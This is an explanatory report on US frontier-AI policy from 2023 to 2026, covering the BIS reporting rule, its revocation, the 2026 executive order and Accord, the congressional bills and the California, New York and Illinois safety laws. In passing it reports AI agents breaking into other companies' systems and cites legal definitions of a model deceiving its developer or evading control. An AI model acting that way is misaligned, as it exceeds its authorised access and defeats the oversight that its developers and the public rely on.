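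Suppose that in March a company decides to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations in August. It would have to tell BIS by 15 April, because the quarterly notice due that day covers plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have 7 days, though it could ask for more time. Its next quarterly notice would be due on 15 July.

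These deadlines applied to the company, while BIS had no deadline for sending its questions. The company could start its training run while BIS was still reading the answers. The proposed rule did not require BIS's approval or allow BIS to delay a release.

A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this every quarter. After seven confirmations in a row, it would not have to file again until it had something to report.

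The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order: training activities, the ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, which was any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It said the order mandated this, but the order lists only three subjects for model developers. BIS also reserved the right to ask about other topics. These could conceivably have included bias, since the proposed rule kept the order's definition of red-teaming, which mentions discriminatory outputs, but nothing in BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that it planned to ask about it.

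The rule would also have changed some of the interim thresholds. The 10^26 figure for general models stayed, but BIS left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, the rule would have raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center. Owners would have had to calculate a cluster's speed "without sparsity", meaning without counting a shortcut that lets some chips skip zeros and so appear faster. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would have counted as two operations. A company that counted it as one could have halved its total and ended up below the threshold.

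The duty would have applied to anyone in the United States and any organization formed under US law, including universities and the foreign branches of US companies, whether or not they had signed the pledges. Elon Musk's company xAI, which was not among the sixteen signatories, would have had to report a large enough training run. BIS expected the new reporting to take about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies reported, the most it expected.

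### How AI companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI commented on the proposal, and neither opposed mandatory reporting, according to Bullock. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. It also asked BIS to adjust some definitions and to handle the companies' sensitive answers securely.

OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely for ensuring that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Those limits would have removed much of the freedom BIS had given itself to ask about other topics, and made the government less able to respond to dangers nobody had foreseen when writing the standard questions.

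Bullock was not surprised by the mild response, because the leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. That may be part of the explanation, but the duty was also light. He describes it as requiring little more than an email or two every few months. A company with thousands of employees had little reason to challenge it in court, especially if it hoped to sell its models to the government.

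The voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when. Bullock thought the main difference under the rule was that BIS would choose the questions, and a company that ignored them would break the law. He also thought the program would teach officials which information about advanced models was worth collecting, a skill that any more ambitious regulation would need. He expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, but BIS had not finalized it when Trump took office.

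### What happened to the other pledges

Biden gave most of the remaining subjects to government agencies. Under section 4.1, NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models. It also had to adapt its existing guidance on AI risks and secure software to generative AI, and begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Developers had no legal duty to follow any of this. The red-teaming guidelines could still have affected what companies reported under section 4.2(a), since they were meant to replace the interim list of tests.

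Section 4.5 took a similar approach to AI-generated content, the subject of pledge 5. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods for labeling such content, detecting it and tracing its origin, and another 180 days to issue guidance based on the report. The order's definition of synthetic content included text, which pledge 5 had left out, but this had little practical effect because no company had to follow the guidance.

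The order set out to label only the government's own content. After Commerce finished its guidance, the White House budget office would have another 180 days to instruct federal agencies on marking what they published. If every office had used its full time, those instructions would have been due in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order. Biden also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to "consider" changing them in light of the guidance. Such a change could have applied to companies that sold to the government, and it was the closest the order came to requiring anyone in the private sector to mark AI-generated content. Lawmakers elsewhere later imposed marking duties directly on companies.

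The order was equally cautious about developers publishing their model weights on purpose, which pledge 3 had not addressed. Section 4.6 gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public on the risks and benefits and send the President recommendations. Companies could keep publishing weights in the meantime, but would have had to report on any model above the threshold.

Section 4 does not address pledge 4, to reward outsiders who find flaws. Its closest provision to pledge 7's promise to protect children instructs Commerce to study ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material. On pledge 8, to use AI for society's benefit and train people to work with it, Biden committed his administration to supporting education and research but required nothing of the companies.

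## What was left of the federal duties after the order was revoked?

No federal duty to report on frontier models survived in practice. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, when the rule on quarterly reports was still a proposal. Since then the federal government has relied on the companies' cooperation. They let officials test their models by agreement, and six of them signed new promises at the White House in September 2026. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would turn some of the 2023 pledges into duties, but none had become law by early December 2026.

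### The revocation and the unfinished rule

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy and required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

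In July 2024 the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that agencies had completed every task due within 270 days of Biden's order. Revoking an order does not by itself withdraw the guidance agencies have already published under it. But developers had never been required to follow that guidance, so their legal duties were the same whether or not it was withdrawn.

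The duty to report was easier to end, because it depended on BIS asking questions. BIS had sent one survey, in January 2024, and is not known to have sent another. It had proposed requiring quarterly reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but never issued a final rule.

BIS is not known to have withdrawn the proposal either. The policy database AGORA, in its entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists the rule as not finalized, but the entry relies on a copy from November 2024, before Trump took office. The Department of Commerce's later *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which covers the 2026 fiscal year, describes three upcoming BIS rules, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but does not mention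 the reporting rule. Since the department included only the rules it considered most important, the omission is evidence that BIS had lost interest in the proposal, but not that it had formally withdrawn it.

In the same plan, the department promised to formally rescind Biden's export rule on AI chips and model weights, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. That rule was final, so it stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it. A proposed rule, by contrast, has no legal force, and an agency can leave one unfinished for years. A withdrawal of the proposed rule would normally appear under RIN 0694-AJ55 in the Federal Register or the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation.

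Whether BIS abandoned the proposal or withdrew it makes no difference to the companies. A future president who wanted to revive the rule would probably have to ask for public comments again either way, because BIS based the proposal on an order that has since been revoked and on the AI industry as it was in 2024.

### Testing by agreement

Trump's advisers published their AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. AGORA classes it as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies. The plan recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not oblige any developer to take part.

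CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from August 2024, cover access to major new models before and after their release. By June 2026, CAISI was working voluntarily with both companies and with Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

This cooperation lets CAISI's staff test models themselves, whereas Biden's order would have given officials only a company's account of its own tests. It is also a more definite form of pledge 2, the loosely worded promise to share information with governments. But a developer can legally refuse to join, and has less reason to volunteer if it has something to hide.

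### The 2026 order on checking models before release

In the spring of 2026 the administration seemed ready to go further. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April but limited access to a small group of partners, because the model appeared able to find security flaws in software worldwide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

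Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May, with executives from several AI companies present, but called off the ceremony. He told reporters that he didn't like parts of the text and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). A draft that Politico published the next day would have given the government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the delay followed objections from the industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

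On 2 June Trump signed a shorter version without a ceremony. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks and cyberdefense, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

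Those 30 days come before the company releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone else in December, the government could have it from 1 September. The order gives officials no further review period before the December release.

The order also states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance". A company can refuse access, or grant it and then release the model against the government's advice. The White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight government overreach.

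PPC Land considers the logic of Trump's order "structurally identical" to that of the Biden policy he abolished, since both were meant to show officials powerful models before the public saw them. Their methods differ a good deal, however. Biden's order required reports from developers but did not give officials the model itself, whereas Trump's offers them the model and requires no reports. Biden's order also covered biological weapons, self-replication and the protection of model weights. Trump's framework selects models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

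Measuring capabilities is arguably an improvement on Biden's computation threshold. However, developers could apply that threshold themselves, while they cannot check a model against a classified benchmark unless the government shares the results. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the order but criticized the administration for having to redo something it had "hastily dismantled" the year before.

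### The 2026 Accord beside the 2023 pledges

Trump's closest counterpart to the 2023 commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The signing came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

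| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies by July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Internal controls | Red-teaming for major public releases within scope; restricted access to model weights | Monitoring of models during training and deployment; a team to check that the controls work |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts take part in red-teaming | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
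| Board committee | None | Independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports |
| Acting on problems | No promise | Problems to be "remediated" |
| Public reports | For significant new releases within scope | None |
| Legal penalties | None | None |

Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, but xAI had not. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had signed in 2023.

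The Accord describes "four layers of controls and audits", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording of each. In the first layer, the companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Pledge 1 concerned tests for public releases. The Accord also covers training, which is an advance because an AI agent can break into another company's computers long before anyone releases it. However, the first layer omits self-replication, radiological weapons and bias, all of which are in pledge 1.

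The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems get fixed. This addresses the biggest gap in pledge 1, which let a company find a danger and do nothing. But the four layers set no deadline for fixes, and the companies did not promise to hold back a model until they had fixed the problems.

The independent experts in pledge 1 try to make the model misbehave, while the outside auditor in the third layer assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass the audit. This is a familiar weakness of audits without an outside standard. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document neither sets technical standards for what an auditor must test nor names the auditors. The option of hiring an "evaluator"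 does leave room for someone who tests the model directly.

The board committee in the fourth layer has no equivalent in the 2023 text. It makes some directors clearly responsible for safety, and they would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told them about a problem. However, the auditors and the internal team report to the committee, and none of the four layers requires a report to the public or the government. The companies that made the 2023 commitments had at least promised public reports in pledge 6.

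The four layers also leave out protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and marking AI-generated content. A separate promise to meet regularly and develop safety standards resembles the forum in pledge 2. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this promise could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development.

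The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is no more enforceable than the 2023 commitments. It creates no legal duty or penalty, and no federal agency is assigned to supervise compliance. The FTC could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, but it would face the same difficulties of proof as with the older pledges. The White House presented the 2023 pledges as a bridge to binding rules, whereas the Accord's signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. They said they would carry out the layers whether or not a law required it.

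The administration has since added some dates. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and two others. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December members of the force met the companies, and the White House announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out:

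- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

The White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, while accounts of the September signing named xAI. The timetable makes the Accord easier to check than most of the 2023 pledges, which had no dates. In a few months anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, though the companies may not have to answer.

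### Attempts to displace state law

While the federal government relied on voluntary measures, states began to pass binding laws on frontier AI. Trump and many Republicans in Congress wanted to preempt these laws, using federal law to stop or limit them.

The first attempt to block state AI laws, led by Senator Ted Cruz in 2025, would have barred states from enforcing them for ten years without putting anything in their place. It passed the House, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a version of it from a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). If it had become law, a company could have been free of both the federal reporting duty and any state replacement until the mid-2030s.

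Trump then tried to pressure the states himself. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered "onerous". It also directed Commerce to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws. The order called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws.

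A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and a statutory conflict is difficult to argue without a federal statute on frontier AI. Threatening to withhold money may work better, particularly if a state values the broadband funds more than its AI law. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and Broadband Breakfast described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts by June 2026.

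On 20 March 2026 the administration sent Congress a more detailed request. It wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Lennett, but to let states keep generally applicable laws, such as those that protect consumers and children. States could still decide zoning for data centers and set rules for their own use of AI. The administration opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI and preferred to leave AI to existing agencies and industry standards.

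The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) did ask Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation. These duties to act would be much firmer than pledge 7's vague promise to protect children. But Lennett's summary of the framework includes no requirement to red-team models, secure their weights or publish safety reports. If Congress had adopted the framework in that form, it could have displaced state duties on those subjects without creating federal ones.

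Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, offered her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech to try to win over its opponents, some of them in her own party.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on checking models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would block some state laws for three years but also give the largest developers federal duties. The 269-page text was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

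The main duties would fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. These would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. All except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

Each company would have to publish a frontier AI framework, as in California and New York. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Most of the dangers in pledge 1 could fit this definition if the harm were large enough, but bias and discrimination would not.

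Every six months, licensed independent auditors with full access to the company's records, staff and systems would check whether it was following its published plan. These regular outside checks would make the duty to follow the plan fairly strong. Under the Accord, by contrast, a company picks its own auditor and its own standard. The draft would still let the company write the plan it is audited against.

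Before releasing a new model, the company would also have to publish which risks it had assessed, what it found and what it did in response. This requirement resembles pledges 1 and 6 and goes further than the confidential reports under Biden's order.

A company that failed to comply could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 30 days could cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue up to $30 million, or 6% of that revenue. By comparison, the maximum fine for ignoring the government's questions under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. CAISI would oversee the new system. Congress would establish CAISI in law for the first time and give it $300 million over three years.

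In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, and apply general laws such as those against fraud. The distinction between development and deployment would be hard to apply. A state law requiring developers to test a model before release fairly clearly regulates development, but one requiring them to report accidents after release could count as regulating either.

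The preemption, transparency and audit provisions would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The states would then recover their powers when the federal duties ended. That might reassure supporters of state regulation, but a company could spend the three years lobbying Congress to renew the preemption and let the audits lapse.

Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen were among those who attacked its preemption clause. Several House Democrats rejected the text within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group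 also objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and the midterm elections

Trahan and Obernolte followed the draft with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Crowell & Moring describe its main elements as internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. These resemble the four layers of the Accord, which came two months later, so the Accord's six signatories have voluntarily promised some of what the bill would require.

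The midterm elections of 3 November changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Trahan's party will control the House from January. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan then began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

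Her new version would preempt only state AI laws that are less stringent than the federal one. If the federal law required an audit every year, for example, a state could still require one every six months but could not keep a rule that required one only every two years. The June draft would have preempted both state rules for three years if they regulated how companies develop models. Her change would therefore deny Trump and the industry most of what they wanted from a federal law, which may explain Obernolte's reluctance.

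The rewrite would also require more reporting of safety incidents. Developers would face new audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human help. None of the eight pledges mentions this, although pledge 1 covers a model's ability to copy itself.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act. Beyer also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose roughly two dozen members, from both parties, plan to help write AI bills. The business group Leadership Now Project called for mandatory incident reports and for government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. No company agreed in the 2023 pledges to let the government stop a release.

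In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill under revision and the SAFE AI Act was an outline. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new Democratic majority will be too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

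## Which promises returned in state laws on frontier AI?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bring back parts of pledge 1 (red-teaming), pledge 2 (sharing information) and pledge 6 (public reports). Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of the laws sets a standard for testing or forbids a company to release a dangerous model. They also focus on catastrophes, so they leave out the bias and discrimination covered by pledge 1. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force, with New York's and Illinois's due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

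### The bill California's governor vetoed

California lawmakers first passed a much stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It consisted largely of duties to act, and it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against tampering and make sure it could be shut down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent that. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

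SB 1047 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have closed the biggest gap in pledge 1, which let a company release a model regardless of its test results.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

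Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so it also targets the largest models. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Lawmakers wrote that they intended to create more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it.

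### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, or further training to adapt an existing model. For example, a developer that used 9×10^25 operations for the original training run and 2×10^25 for fine-tuning would be over the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

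The September 2023 pledges did not cover a cheaper, slightly weaker version of a company's best model, but SB 53 requires a report on such a version if its training used enough computation.

| Provision of SB 53 | Who must comply | Closest pledge | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and keep to it | Large developers | 1 | Duty to follow a published plan |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | 6 | Duty to disclose |
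| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | 2 | Duty to disclose |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 2 | Duty to disclose |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | None | Duty to act, in the form of a ban |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous channel | None | Duty to act |

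The framework is the part of SB 53 closest to pledge 1. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights. A company might write that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, bring in outside biologists, and hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help. If it then doesn't bring in the biologists, it breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue.

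The company must also describe how it reviews its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. This requirement goes further than pledge 1, but the law lets the company choose which results, if any, would stop a release.

The report on each new model corresponds to pledge 6. Developers must publish it by the day of release. The basic version gives only the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and tests that many companies already publish.

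SB 53 requires less than pledge 6 did, because the report need not cover a model's general limitations or its effects on fairness and bias. But the law is stricter about withholding information. Pledge 6 let a company leave out a dangerous finding without telling anyone. Under SB 53, a developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

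Two further provisions specify what pledge 2 left vague. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This matters because a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it.

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

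- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if it kills or injures someone;
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, if it kills or injures someone;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer would not automatically have to report an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below catastrophic, the developer has to report the break-in only if the agent deceived the developer in this way.

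The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, about its compliance with its own framework. A developer has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can enforce the ban without showing that a statement mattered to ordinary customers, which the FTC would have to show.

Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report catastrophic dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers without retaliation. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. A marketing employee who came across an alarming test result would not get these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of violations.

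Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### From societal risk to catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

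- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list includes nuclear weapons, which pledge 1 left out. It does not name self-replication, but a model that copied itself onto outside computers could well be evading control.

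The definition is much narrower on cyberattacks than pledge 1, which covered a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in general. If a criminal used a model to write malicious software and then directed each step of an attack on a power company, the attack would have human oversight. It would therefore probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, unless the model had also escaped someone's control.

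The promises on bias and discrimination did not return. A model that helped thousands of employers turn down qualified women could harm far more than 50 people without killing or injuring any of them or damaging property. The single-incident rule excludes other widespread harms. If a model carried out 100 unrelated frauds worth $20 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would reach the threshold. Losses in the value of a company's shares do not count, and neither does information that a model gives out if it is already publicly available in much the same form.

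SB 53 leaves the part of pledge 1 on societal risks voluntary. Lawmakers had some reason for this, since they wanted to track severe risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and other laws already deal with discrimination. Biden's reporting duty had also left out bias.

### Can a company comply with a weak plan?

One criticism of SB 53 is that a company writes the rules it has to follow. A developer that publishes a detailed framework promising twelve tests, and then runs only eleven, has broken the law. Another developer with a similar model might promise only to "assess risks as appropriate" and run two tests. It may have complied, although it knows much less about its model than the first developer does.

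A company can also change its plan, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that expects to miss one of its own safety requirements could therefore drop the requirement first, as long as it publicly justifies the change.

Supporters see the law as a critical first step toward transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. They can point to several provisions in response to the criticism. A framework must cover all ten subjects to comply. Because the frameworks are public, customers, journalists and rival developers can compare them, and a company that weakens its plan has to explain why. Employees can report gaps between the plan and the company's practice. Lawmakers also noted that the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.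 On that view, the law is mainly meant to keep developers from abandoning a practice that most of them already accept.

This is a decent answer for a company that starts with a strong plan and wants to retreat from it. It is less convincing for a company whose plan was vague from the start, since that company has no public retreat to explain and a whistleblower has little to measure it against. But the law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If those become more precise, vague plans will at least look worse by comparison.

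The public also cannot see everything the state learns, because incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary of incidents, and the attorney general must produce a summary of whistleblower reports. During the law's first year, outsiders had no official count of incidents and no way to demand the reports.

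### What New York does differently

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a tougher form than the final law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that takes much of its text from SB 53 but keeps some of New York's own provisions.

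Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. They also dropped the requirement that developers publish their safety plans before releasing a model.

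New York's RAISE Act kept its deadline for incident reports, which gives frontier developers 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open after the evidence has become fairly clear. A report written after three days may contain little that is certain, but the law allows the developer to amend it later.

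New York also requires large developers to register, and the 2023 pledges have nothing similar. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. The state does not examine the model. The developer gives its names and addresses and, if it is privately held, lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or other material information changes. Failing to file can cost it $1,000 a day.

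The statements and incident reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. This office may become the most important difference from California because it can write rules, including rules that require more reporting or publication, such as making developers publish information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to add to what developers must publish. New York's office can therefore make up for some vague frameworks without waiting for the legislature. Its first summary of incidents is due in January 2028.

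None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* corresponds to SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers. An employee in New York would have to rely on other law.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports.

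Much of the Illinois law repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects the framework must cover and the whistleblower protections. It also adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois also requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027 and to renew their registration every year.

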